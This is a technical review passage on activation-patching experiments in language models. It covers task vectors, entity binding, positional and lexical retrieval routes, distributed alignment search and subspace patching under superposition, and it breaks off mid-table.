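Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined attention heads that already seemed, on the usual evidence, to represent a computation. Quirke tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on five families of simple questions, with 25 items in each family. The questions covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

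In Qwen, setting the outputs of five selected heads to zero lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 for clock-time questions, compared with at most 0.486 for any other family. A simple classifier could identify a question's family from such sets of heads with 77–91% accuracy. Restoring the leading head's original output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. A researcher could reasonably conclude that this head signals to later layers which operation to perform.

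Quirke tested that conclusion by copying the head's output from a question that required adding hours into a matched question that required subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209, multiplying its probability by about 3.4. That increase alone doesn't show that the patch transferred addition, because a source that asked for the same computation as the question being patched raised the log-probability by 1.338, or about 3.8 times. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely. Quirke concludes that the patch moved broad context from the source prompt rather than the operation.

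This is plausible because the head is in the first layer, where it can only mix the tokens' initial vectors. Copying its output at every position of the prompt therefore brings over much of the source's text.

The study describes four controls, each for a different rival explanation:

| Control | What the experimenter patches in | What an effect as large as the main patch's would suggest |
|---|---|---|
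| Same computation | A state from a prompt that asks for the base's computation in a different surface form | The patch moves general context |
| Same answer | A state from a prompt with the same answer but a different computation | The patch moves something linked to the answer, or general context |
| Same prompt | The base run's own state | The patching procedure itself disturbs the model |
| Norm-matched random | A random vector of the same length | The size of the change explains the effect |

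For clock times, Quirke gives a figure only for the first of these, and its meaning depends on the source prompt. According to the paper's glossary, the control source and the base require the same computation. Here that is subtraction, so the control patch shouldn't favour the result of an addition. But the paper's shorter description, "a different surface form of the same computation", could also mean a second addition question. In that case, a patch that carried addition should raise the score about as much as the original did, so the control would not be evidence that the original patch failed to carry addition. Quirke uses the glossary's definition. On either reading, the rise in impossible answers suggests a broad effect.

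In Mistral's number comparisons, patching the five selected heads from a question with the opposite relation reduced the share of prompts on which the right answer ranked first from 0.730 to 0.645. The same-answer control reduced it from 0.725 to 0.600, so it disturbed the model's choice at least as much as the main patch did. Elsewhere the patches had almost no effect. For one head on digits in Llama and one on dates in Mistral, the log-probability of the source's answer rose by only 0.001.

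None of the tests produced a clean transfer of the computation. They covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question family, and Quirke doesn't give full uncertainty intervals for this part of the study. The difference between 1.209 and 1.338 may therefore be noise, but the argument depends only on the addition source having no clear advantage.

Quirke used two positive controls, cases where a transferable state should exist, to check whether the method could detect a transfer. In the first, adding a function vector to a Qwen prompt that left the task unclear raised success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite relation, the same vector left success at 0.00. So the method can detect a vector that fills in a missing task, but this control doesn't show that it could detect one that overrides a stated task.

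The second positive control did involve overriding. Quirke trained three two-layer transformers, from different random starting points, to add and subtract modulo 10. In one of them, copying the residual-stream state at the operation cue almost completely switched the computation. Adding an average difference vector in that model raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, while the best random vector of equal length reached 0.33. The other two models didn't form such a compact state, so their results are inconclusive.

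The main tests patched the outputs of attention heads, not whole residual-stream vectors, in three models with 7–8 billion parameters. The failures don't show that a whole-vector patch would fail on the same questions, since another head or an MLP might carry the operation. Hendel and colleagues overrode the task in a prompt by patching whole vectors, but their base prompts showed the task through examples instead of stating it. A whole-vector patch also copies more context than a single-head patch, so it needs a same-computation control at least as much.

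Quirke tested one direction in Qwen's residual stream, in problems such as (a + b) × c. The direction separated inner additions from inner subtractions well, but adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way. A small effect is still possible, since the upper confidence limit with so few trials is about 11%. One of the two ways, the added vector barely changed the output.

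### New tokens under the same rule

Patching from a source prompt that has the same rule but different tokens tests whether the patch depends on the particular words in its prompt. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses sequences of three arbitrary tokens. Under the rule ABA, the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The model sees some complete sequences and then has to finish a new one.

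Wessel copied the outputs of a group of attention heads at the last position from a run with ten examples into a run with one. These heads, which earlier researchers had named symbolic induction heads, seem to work out the pattern. In the matched condition, the base prompt's only example was also the last example in the source. In the shuffled condition, the source followed the same rule but had no tokens in common with the base. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under ABA:

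| Model | No patch | Matched source | Shuffled source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 |

Changing the tokens did not reduce the gain in Llama. Only 69% of the gain remained in Gemma and 52% in Qwen, so in those two models the patch probably carried some information about the particular tokens as well as the rule. Part of Llama's gain may not be specific to these heads, because patching other heads chosen at random raised its accuracy to 66.5%. In Gemma, patching random heads lowered accuracy to 9%.

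Besides shuffling the tokens under a fixed rule, Wessel kept the query fixed and changed the rule. The base prompt contained two tokens and no examples. One source prompt had ten ABA examples and the other had ten ABB examples, and both ended in the same two tokens. Wessel patched the induction heads together with the heads that retrieve the answer. With the ABA source, Gemma repeated the first token 56% of the time, compared with 1% without a patch. With the ABB source, it repeated the second token 72.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% without a patch. The base prompt was identical in both cases, so the difference must have come from the patched outputs.

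A function vector for ABA, summed over 29 heads in Gemma, had a similar effect only when amplified. It brought accuracy to 2% at its natural strength and to 86% at 25 times that strength. A random vector of the same length gave 0%. When Wessel disabled the retrieval heads, the amplified vector brought accuracy to only 13%. The vector evidently supplies the rule, which later heads must still apply to the tokens in the prompt.

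### What remains bundled with the task

Wessel's two tests give the best evidence here that patched activations can carry a rule, because one varies the tokens and the other varies the rule. But every prompt had the same layout, with the same separator and line breaks, so the tests don't show whether the result holds when the format changes. The tests also used selected head outputs, not whole residual-stream vectors.

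The studies that change a prompt's wording or format, by contrast, don't systematically compare two tasks within each new format. When Opiełka and colleagues patch from multiple choice into open-ended English, for example, the increase of 0.23 could come from the relation or from a more general signal that the examples are consistent and worth following.

An experiment could separate task from format by varying them independently. If the base prompt asks for synonyms in an open-ended format, the source prompts could ask for antonyms in the same format, antonyms in multiple choice, and synonyms in multiple choice. If the patch carries the relation in a form that doesn't depend on format, both antonym sources should make the antonym more likely, and the synonym source should not. If only the open-ended antonym source does so, the patch either carries a joint representation, such as "antonym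 in an open-ended prompt", or needs a matching format to have any effect. The experiment would also need to track tokens such as the opening bracket, because a patch can transfer the format without changing the probability of the antonym.

Style in the ordinary sense remains almost untested. Nadaf's "formal" templates are phrases such as "Antonym relation: {X} maps to", which differ from the others in wording but hardly in tone. None of these experiments varies politeness, dialect, spelling mistakes, prompt length or persona. They would also miss most effects of style, because they score only a single token, a short answer or a choice between candidates. A patch that produced the right antonym and then made the model continue in the source prompt's tone would get the same score as one that transferred only the task.

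## Does a patch carry a position, a token or the answer itself?

Most of the controls described so far need a second patch, but we can learn more from a single patch by choosing prompts for which each candidate feature would lead the model to a different word. The model's output then shows which candidate had the most influence.

To build such a pair, the experimenter lists the variables that the patched site might represent. For each one, they work out what the base run would output if only that variable took its value from the source. They then adjust the prompts until these outputs differ from one another and from the base run's original output.

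### Names and places in the IOI task

In the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022, some heads signal to the name movers which name to avoid. For the base prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the signal could amount to "avoid John" or to "avoid the second name in the opening". As mentioned earlier, the circuit tracks both. The table shows which name the patched model should prefer if the patch supplied only one of these signals, or if it supplied the source's finished answer:

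| Source prompt | Name to avoid | Place to avoid | Finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | John | John | John |
| John and Mary …, John gave | Mary | John | Mary |
| Tom and Anna …, Tom gave | Neither Mary nor John | John | Anna |

The first source can't distinguish the three explanations, because all of them predict "John". The second distinguishes name from position, but not the name signal from the finished answer, because with only two names, avoiding John means choosing Mary. Using new names distinguishes all three explanations.

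In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) used prompt pairs with different names in the same order, so a patch can't carry a difference in position. In GPT-2 small, patching the output of one name mover head at the last token gave a recovery of 1.02. That effect must come from the names, but the head may have just copied the answer from the source prompt.

### A four-option question

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, include multiple-choice questions in a set of tasks for comparing interpretability methods. One of them states that a box is brown, asks for its colour, and offers gray, black, white and brown as options A to D. The benchmark pairs each question with versions that have other letters or another order of options. Changing both at once, and the colour too, gives a pair like this:

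| | Base prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A box is brown. | A box is white. |
| First option | A. gray | Q. gray |
| Second option | B. black | T. white |
| Third option | C. white | M. brown |
| Fourth option | D. brown | X. black |
| Correct answer | D | T |

Suppose we copy the vector at the last token from the source run into the base run. The output depends on what the later layers take from it:

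| What the patch supplies | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the answer | D |
| A pointer to the second option | B |
| The colour white | C |
| The answer token itself | T |

Each change is necessary. If the source kept the letters A to D in order, its answer would be B, so the pointer and answer-token explanations would predict the same output. If it changed the letters but left the right option in fourth place, the pointer explanation would predict D, which is also the output without the patch. The colour explanation would also predict D if the box were brown in both prompts.

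If we patch the last token after the final layer, the output has to be T, because it depends only on the patched vector. If patching at an earlier layer gives B, that would suggest that the model locates the right option before it looks up the letter. The layer at which the output changes from B to T would then show roughly where the lookup happens.

A vector that supplied both the place and the colour might still produce B, so it helps to record the logits of all four letters. The model also has to be able to answer both prompts. Mueller and colleagues report that Gemma-2 2B answers all their multiple-choice questions correctly, while GPT-2 small answers only 6% correctly, so we would learn very little from a failed patch in GPT-2 small.

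### Which country goes with which person?

When a text describes several people, a model has to keep track of which fact belongs to whom. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, the model needs the names, the countries and the pairing between them.

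In "How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?", Feng and Steinhardt studied texts that pair people with countries, such as Alice with France and Bob with another country. They proposed that the model attaches an abstract tag, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. If so, the vector at "France" bundles a country with a tag. They first replaced the residual vectors at "France", at every layer, with those from the first country in another text. LLaMA-30b then answered questions about Alice with the new country's capital, while its answers about Bob stayed the same. On their account, both countries had the first pair's tag, so the patch changed the country but not the tag.

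To move the tags without the countries, they averaged the difference between the vectors of the second and the first country over 500 samples. Particular countries average out, which should leave the difference between the tags. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should reverse the pairing. The same operation on the names should reverse it too, and doing both should restore it. The table gives the model's accuracy according to the original pairing:

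| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most informative because, if the added vectors had merely disturbed the model, adding two should have lowered accuracy more than adding one. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher.

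The tags also work across some tasks. On the capitals task with three pairs per text, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, tag differences estimated on the same task gave 0.88. Differences estimated on a task about fruits gave 0.80, and those from short biographies gave only 0.47.

Feng and Steinhardt also altered the model's encoding of position so that the two names in effect swapped places in the text. The answers hardly changed, so the tag is not simply the word's location. It could still mean something like "first pair" or "second pair", since the model may assign the tag as it reads and keep it afterwards. They also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism instead of binding IDs.

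### Position, query word or direct pointer

With two or three pairs in a text, an ordinal tag explains the model's answers well. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists, with up to 20 groups of related words. They compared three routes by which a model could find the answer:

- The positional route records which group the question is about, such as the fourth, and takes the answer from that group.
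- The lexical route records the word in the question and takes the answer from the group that contains this word.
- The reflexive route records a direct pointer to the answer word, which works only if that word occurs in the text.

The model needs the direct pointer because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", so when the model is asked who loves tea, it can't find "Tim" by searching for a vector that mentions tea. It has to retrieve a pointer to "Tim" from a later position.

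Their illustration uses four people and their favourite food or drink:

| | Base prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First group | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second group | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third group | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth group | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

The patch replaces the whole residual vector at the last token. If the positional route controls the output, the model should answer "jam", because the source question is about the second group. The lexical route should produce "ale", which belongs to Ann in the base prompt. The reflexive route should produce "pie", and a patch with no effect should leave the answer as "tea".

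In Gemma-2-2b-it, the last token carried this information at layers 16 to 18. For the first and last groups in a list of 20, the positional route almost entirely determined the answer. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right one, which suggests that the positional information is imprecise there. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and in the two models tested on all ten tasks.

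To measure how much each route matters, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the outputs of patched runs. Let P, L and R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive routes pick out. The score of group *i* is then

score(*i*) = positional weight × bell curve around P + lexical weight (only if *i* = L) + reflexive weight (only if *i* = R)

The bell curve may be wider for groups in the middle. They ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of P, L and R, or 1.2 million in all, and compared the formula's predicted probabilities with the model's. The table shows the agreement on sentences that each give a person, a style of music and an instrument, where 1 means identical probabilities:

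| Formula | Answer is the first item in its group | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three routes | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional route | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical route | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive route | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

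The lexical route hardly matters when the answer comes first in its group, and the reflexive route hardly matters when it comes last. These scores measure how much each route contributes to predicting the output, not what percentage of answers it produces, so a drop from 0.94 to 0.75 doesn't mean that the lexical route produces a fifth of the answers.

A route's influence also depends on the other routes. When L was close to P, the lexical route grew stronger and the positional route weakened. When L was close to R, the reflexive route suppressed the lexical one. Rearranging the same people and foods could therefore change a route's measured share. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional route point to the same answer as one of the other two, the model consistently gave that answer. A researcher who patched with only such prompts would see a strong effect and could easily attribute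 all of it to position.

"Pie" is both the word that the reflexive pointer refers to and the source's answer, so the patch might have copied the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used sources whose answer doesn't occur in the base prompt, such as one in which Ann loves cod. If the patch copied the answer, the model would still output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to refer to in the base prompt.

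The patched model did not answer "cod" at the layer used for the main tests, but it did one layer later. The later result rules out the idea that the model blocks any word missing from its prompt. In this case, the whole-vector patch carries a pointer at one layer and the answer itself at the next.

The routes behaved the same way when the prompts mixed 12 phrasings of the statements, so they don't seem to depend on one template. But when neutral filler sentences lengthened the text to about 10,000 tokens, the lexical route weakened and the positional one became more diffuse.

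### Changing one variable at a time

In some tasks the experimenter can change each input variable separately and see which changes the patch passes on. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find a digit of a number in another base. The input consists of a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from 0 on the right. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The formula is

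answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It suggests that the model might compute Bᴰ first, then the quotient, and then the remainder. Linear classifiers and regressions of this kind, called probes, seemed to support that idea. From the residual stream at D's position, a probe could predict N / Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Yet some of these quantities were nearly as easy to predict before training, so the probes are weak evidence that the model had learned to compute them.

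Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions actually receive from D's position. In attention, each position supplies a key, which determines how much weight other positions give it, and a value, which is the information that they receive. They replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from D's position, at every layer, and left the residual stream there unchanged. Each base prompt had three sources, and each source differed from it in one variable:

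| Variable that differs in the source | Base answer kept | Source answer given |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | – |
| B | 100% | – |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

If this route carried the quotient, changing N or B should have altered the output too. Neither change had any effect, so the output positions evidently use D itself from D's position. The three conditions used the same base prompts, so a difference between prompts can't explain the contrast. The test would have missed a signal that appears only when N and B change together, but a quotient is not such a signal.

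The result concerns one route in three small networks, and the patch replaced only what passed along that route. The residual stream at D's position still contained information about N and B, another case of content that the model doesn't use at the tested site.

Swapping in an activation from another item is a narrower test of whether a patch depends on the particular example. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026, not the Wang who traced the IOI circuit) studied prompts that give a familiar word a new meaning. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor". The target is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" favours "hospital". A neutral version replaces "doctor" with "class". In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the log-probability of "forest" exceeded that of "hospital" by 16.8 in the neutral prompt but by only 8.0 in the conflicting one.

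In patching experiments on five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, Wang redefined words as their opposites, such as "small" meaning "big". Copying the neutral run's residual vectors at three positions (the defined word, the target word in the definition and the later query word) gave recoveries of 0.92 to 1.06. Copying them at only the defined word and the query word, which was always the best pair, gave 0.59 to 0.89.

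High recovery is not very surprising here. The two prompts differ only at the defined word and the query word, and in three of the five models the chosen layer was 2 or 3. Patching those two words so early is close to switching the input. Patching the target word is more interesting because its token is the same in both prompts, so the patch can transfer only what the word's vector has picked up from the context, not the word's identity.

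When Wang kept the other two patches but took the target word's vector from a different item, recovery fell in every tested case. The logit of the familiar wrong answer still fell, but the target's logit fell much further. So the full patch doesn't work only by suppressing the familiar meaning, and its source can't be just any similar definition.

That control doesn't show which item-specific information matters. A vector from another item normally comes from a different target word, so patching it in may replace "big" in the definition with, say, "cold". This alone could lower the logit of "big". Taking the vector of "big" from a different sentence that also defines some word as "big" would keep the token the same and test only the effect of context.

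### Swapping a step in a chain

The looped transformers of Liang and colleagues follow a chain of relations from entity to entity. This allows a further kind of test, in which the predicted output combines something from each run. In one of the two designs, the current entity stays at a fixed position after the list of relations. Liang and colleagues replaced the whole residual vector at that position with the vector from another example at the same stage.

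Suppose the base run has reached Anna and must find her employer next, while the source run has reached Ben and must find his birthplace. If the patch carries only the entity, the next result should be Ben's employer. If it carries the finished next step, the result should be Ben's birthplace. No effect would leave Anna's employer. (The real entities and relations are arbitrary symbols.)

In 100% of cases at the fifth step and 95.2% at the fourteenth, the models gave the entity that the base run's relation links to the source's entity, although training had covered only eleven steps. They never gave the base run's original next entity. This is good evidence that the patched vector supplies the entity and that the relation comes from elsewhere.

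In the other design, the first swaps used sources with a different starting entity but the same relations. Patching the fifth position led to the source's final answer in 73.4% of cases. Because the relations matched, applying the base's relation to the source's entity gave the same next entity as in the source, so the vector could have carried either the entity or a result computed in advance. To distinguish these possibilities, Liang and colleagues moved an early entity's vector to position 12, where a different relation came next. The entity predicted by the new relation reached an average probability of 0.336, compared with 0.037 for the one that had followed in the source.

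In another control, Liang and colleagues patched one step with a vector from a run that had reached the same entity by a different path. If only the entity mattered, this patch should have changed nothing, but the probability of the correct next entity fell from 0.745 to 0.344. It fell to 0.038 when the source was at a different entity. The entity clearly matters, but replacing the vector also disrupted something that the two runs didn't share. To explain this, Liang and colleagues point to the entity's computational status and other information about the path.

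### Properties that cannot vary separately

All these designs depend on finding prompts that change one rival variable while holding the other fixed. When one variable is a function of another, only some of these changes are possible. An experimenter can replace Paris with Lyon to test for an effect of the city with the country held fixed, but can't test for an effect of the country alone, because changing a real city's country means changing the city.

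Using several cities from each country helps a little, because if Paris and Lyon both make a model answer in terms of France, the effect doesn't depend on one city. But as with Merkel and Biden, the patched vector might represent either the country or the city, from which later layers derive the country. A prompt could also state that Paris is in Italy, but the model might then represent the statement as fiction, which adds another difference between the runs.

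Variables can sometimes be separated even when one depends on the others. In the digit task, Bᴰ can't change unless B or D does, but both can change while Bᴰ stays the same. For example, let N = 255, with B = 4 and D = 2 in the base run and B = 2 and D = 4 in the source run. The power is 16 in both runs, but the answer is 3 in the base run and 1 in the source run. A patch that carried only the power would leave the answer at 3, one that carried only D would give 0, and one that carried the finished answer would give 1.

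If two properties entail each other, no pair of inputs can differ in one but not the other. For example, a whole number is even exactly when it is divisible by two, and a triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles. If a model represented two such properties in separate directions, every change of input that affected one would affect the other, so a whole-vector patch would always change both. Only a patch that changed just one of the directions could tell them apart.

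## How can a patch be confined to one feature?

A whole-vector patch adds the entire difference between the source vector and the base vector. To change a single feature, an experimenter has to work out which part of that difference represents it and add only that part. One approach is to look for a subspace that represents the feature. Another is to describe the vector as a list of feature strengths and edit one entry.

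### Patching a subspace

Suppose that a feature corresponds to a direction *p* of length 1. The dot product of *p* with a vector measures how far the vector extends along *p*. Writing h_b for the base vector and h_s for the source vector, the patch is

h_b + (p · (h_s − h_b)) p

Suppose the base vector is (1, 2), the source vector is (5, 4) and *p* is (0.6, 0.8). The source minus the base is (4, 2), and its dot product with *p* is 4. The patch therefore adds 4 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base, which gives (3.4, 5.2). This vector has the source's value of 6.2 along *p* and keeps the base's value of 0.4 along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6).

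Many features need more than one direction. If *P* is a matrix whose *k* columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, the general formula is

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Pᵀ measures the difference along each of the *k* directions, and *P* turns these measurements back into a vector. If *k* equals the number of coordinates, *P* spans the entire space, so PPᵀ leaves every vector unchanged and the formula gives h_s, which is the whole-vector patch.

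Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe the same operation as rotating both vectors, swapping some of the rotated coordinates and rotating back. They illustrate it with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its internal vector is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

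h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose the base inputs are (0, 1), and we want to replace only the first input with the source's value, 1. Both inputs would then be 1, so the right result is "true". The table shows h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 after four different patches:

| What the patch replaces | Source inputs (1, 1) | Source inputs (1, 0) |
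|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | −0.26, false | 0.08, true |
| h₂ only | −0.86, false | −1.80, false |
| Whole vector | 0.08, true | −0.52, false |
| Component along (0.94, 0.34) | 0.08, true | 0.08, true |

Only the last patch is right for both sources. The network represents the first input in a single direction, but that direction has components in both coordinates.

The formula assumes that the feature occupies the same flat subspace for every input and that everything else lies perpendicular to it. A model could break this assumption by using the angle of a two-number vector for one feature and its length for another. No projection could then reliably change the angle without changing the length. Geiger and colleagues note that the rotation could be replaced with any invertible, differentiable function, though such functions are harder to implement efficiently.

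### Choosing the directions

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. An experimenter averages the vectors from sentences with singular subjects, does the same for sentences with plural subjects, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1. Feng and Steinhardt obtained their tag differences by a similar subtraction. A direction found this way contains every average difference between the groups, so if the plural sentences are also longer, it mixes number with sentence length.

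A linear probe gives another candidate, because it classifies vectors by their position along some direction. A direction that works well for reading the feature can still be a bad one to patch along. Suppose the first coordinate is the feature plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the feature exactly, so the ideal probe reads along (1, −1). If two runs differ by 1 in the feature and have the same noise, their difference is (1, 0), but its projection onto the probe's direction is (0.5, −0.5). The patch therefore transfers only half of the change in the first coordinate and also alters the second, which should stay the same. The difference of averages would be (1, 0), which is correct here.

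*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing such methods, uses a more elaborate probe. The procedure trains a linear classifier to predict the feature from the vectors with a subspace removed, while searching for the subspace whose removal most reduces the classifier's accuracy. The patch then swaps that subspace.

Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, without using labels. It doesn't show which directions encode the feature, so Huang and colleagues train a classifier to predict the feature from them and patch the directions with large enough weights. This works only if the feature lines up with directions of high variance, but a feature can strongly affect the output while varying little.

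These three methods fit directions to recorded activations. None of them checks what the model does when a patch changes those directions.

Differential binary masking does check. It looks for a set of coordinates to copy, which means that every column of *P* has a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Trying all the possible sets would take far too long, so the method gives each coordinate *i* an adjustable weight mᵢ between 0 and 1:

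new coordinate = (1 − mᵢ) × base coordinate + mᵢ × source coordinate

Training adjusts the weights so that the patched model gives the desired answer, and a penalty on their sum keeps the number of copied coordinates small. Lowering a setting called the temperature during training pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, so the final patch copies some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged.

Masking relies on the feature having its own coordinates. In the network with the 20-degree rotation, copying h₁, h₂ or both gives a wrong answer for at least one of the two sources, so no mask works. The residual stream likely has the same problem, because its coordinates probably don't have individual meanings.

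### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), from Geiger and colleagues, also learns from the patched output, but it can find directions that span many coordinates. It starts from a causal model, a short program that might describe what the network computes. The experimenter uses this program to determine what a successful patch should do.

In one of their tasks, the input is four objects, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The network has to say whether the two pairs match in being equal or unequal. A natural causal model has two intermediate variables:

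left = (w equals x)

right = (y equals z)

answer = (left equals right)

To test the variable "left", the experimenter takes its value from the source and everything else from the base:

| | Left pair | Right pair | Left | Right | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, B | C, C | false | true | false |
| Source | D, D | E, F | true | false | false |
| Base with "left" from the source | | | true | true | true |

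The last answer is the counterfactual label, the output the causal model predicts for the patch. Here it differs from the answer in both runs. A patch that did nothing would give "false", and so would one that copied the source's whole state.

DAS then trains *P* as follows:

1. Choose a site and a number of directions *k*, and start with a random *P* whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The weights of the network stay fixed throughout.
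2. Pick a base input and a source input, and compute the counterfactual label with the causal model.
3. Run the network on the source and save h_s. Run it on the base, replace h_b with h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b), and let the run finish.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is −log(probability of the counterfactual label). A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.
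5. Use the gradient of the loss to adjust *P* slightly, keeping its columns perpendicular and of length 1.
6. Repeat with many pairs, then test the final *P* on pairs that were not part of the training.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network's answer matches the causal model's. For two variables, DAS can learn two perpendicular subspaces and patch each with values from a different source input. In a small network trained on the equality task, the best pair of subspaces scored 100%, while the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search scored 60%.

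The original method doesn't determine *k*. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to train separately with several values and keep the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns *k*. It trains a rotation together with an adjustable boundary and swaps the coordinates inside the boundary. Huang and colleagues reduce the computation differently, by learning only the *k* directions for the feature instead of a rotation of the entire space.

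### What if the causal model is wrong?

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls methods like DAS "what-then-where" because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches for it in the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that DAS also assumes the transformed vector splits into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable, plus a remainder that doesn't affect the behaviour.

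A bad hypothesis can fail this test. Geiger and colleagues tried a causal model of the equality task with only one intermediate variable, the identity of the first object. Like the natural model, it gives the right answer for every input, because its final step computes the rest. But DAS found no subspace that behaved like this variable much more often than chance.

A causal model can also pass the test and still be misleading. In Geiger and colleagues' second task, BERT, an earlier transformer that reads text in both directions, had to decide whether one sentence makes another true when the two differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" makes "A man is talking to someone in a car" true, because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the relation. The proposed causal model had one variable for whether the first of the two differing words entails the second, and another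 for whether the sentences contain a negation.

At layer 9, DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace for each variable, with 100% accuracy. Geiger and colleagues then kept the entailment subspace fixed and trained a second rotation within it to find the identity of a word. Its accuracy was 97% to 98%. They conclude that the subspace contained representations of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. The same check on the equality network gave chance-level results, so that network does seem to represent equality separately from the objects.

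The entailment subspace therefore had its own bundled features. Patching it transferred two words, and the causal model described their combined effect as one variable. (A trained subspace can also produce the right output by a route that the model doesn't normally use, because DAS optimises the same effect that it later measures.)

### Training a patch to leave other features alone

Ordinary DAS rewards a patch for changing the target feature but does not penalize it for changing others. Suppose the aim is to patch a city's continent. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city", and the counterfactual label is "Asia". A whole-vector patch at the city's name could produce that label by turning Paris into Tokyo altogether.

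Huang and colleagues' multi-task DAS adds examples that would expose this. With the base prompt "People in Paris speak" and the same source, a patch of the continent should leave the answer as "French". The new loss is

loss = loss on the target attribute + average loss on the other attributes

The label for the target attribute comes from the source city, and the labels for the other attributes come from the base city. Both loss terms use the same *P*, so training favours directions that change the continent without changing the language, country or time zone. Masking can use the same two-part loss.

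Some of these labels describe impossible cities. For example, a patch that changes Paris's country from France to Japan should leave its continent as Europe. Multi-task DAS can look for a direction that separates country from continent, but the model may not have one. If later layers derive the continent only from the country, changing the country will change the continent too. Huang and colleagues accept this limit and treat a failure to separate two attributes as possible evidence about how the model organises its knowledge.

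The result also depends on which other attributes the experimenter lists. Multi-task DAS does not directly penalize changes to a feature that appears in none of the training questions.

A feature may also span several layers. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, train subspaces in two or four neighbouring layers together. In one of their examples, a patch from Australia should change the class of Amsterdam from "city" to "country", but the model should still place Amsterdam in the Netherlands. Each layer has its own *P* and its own source vector. The base vector at each later layer already includes the effects of the earlier patches, so training has to account for them.

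### When feature directions overlap

All these methods use perpendicular directions for reading and writing. In superposition, though, feature directions overlap, so a projection onto one also includes part of another.

Suppose two features have directions u = (1, 0) and v = (0.5, 0.866). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.5. The base run has neither feature, so its vector is (0, 0). The source run has both at strength 1, so its vector is u + v = (1.5, 0.866). We want to transfer only the first feature.

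The projection of the source vector on *u* is 1.5, not 1, because *v* points partly in the same direction. The subspace patch therefore gives (1.5, 0) and writes the first feature at one and a half times its proper strength. Adding only *u*, with its true coefficient of 1, gives (1, 0). The table compares these patches with two others:

| Patch | Resulting vector | Reading along u | Reading along v |
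|---|---|---|---|
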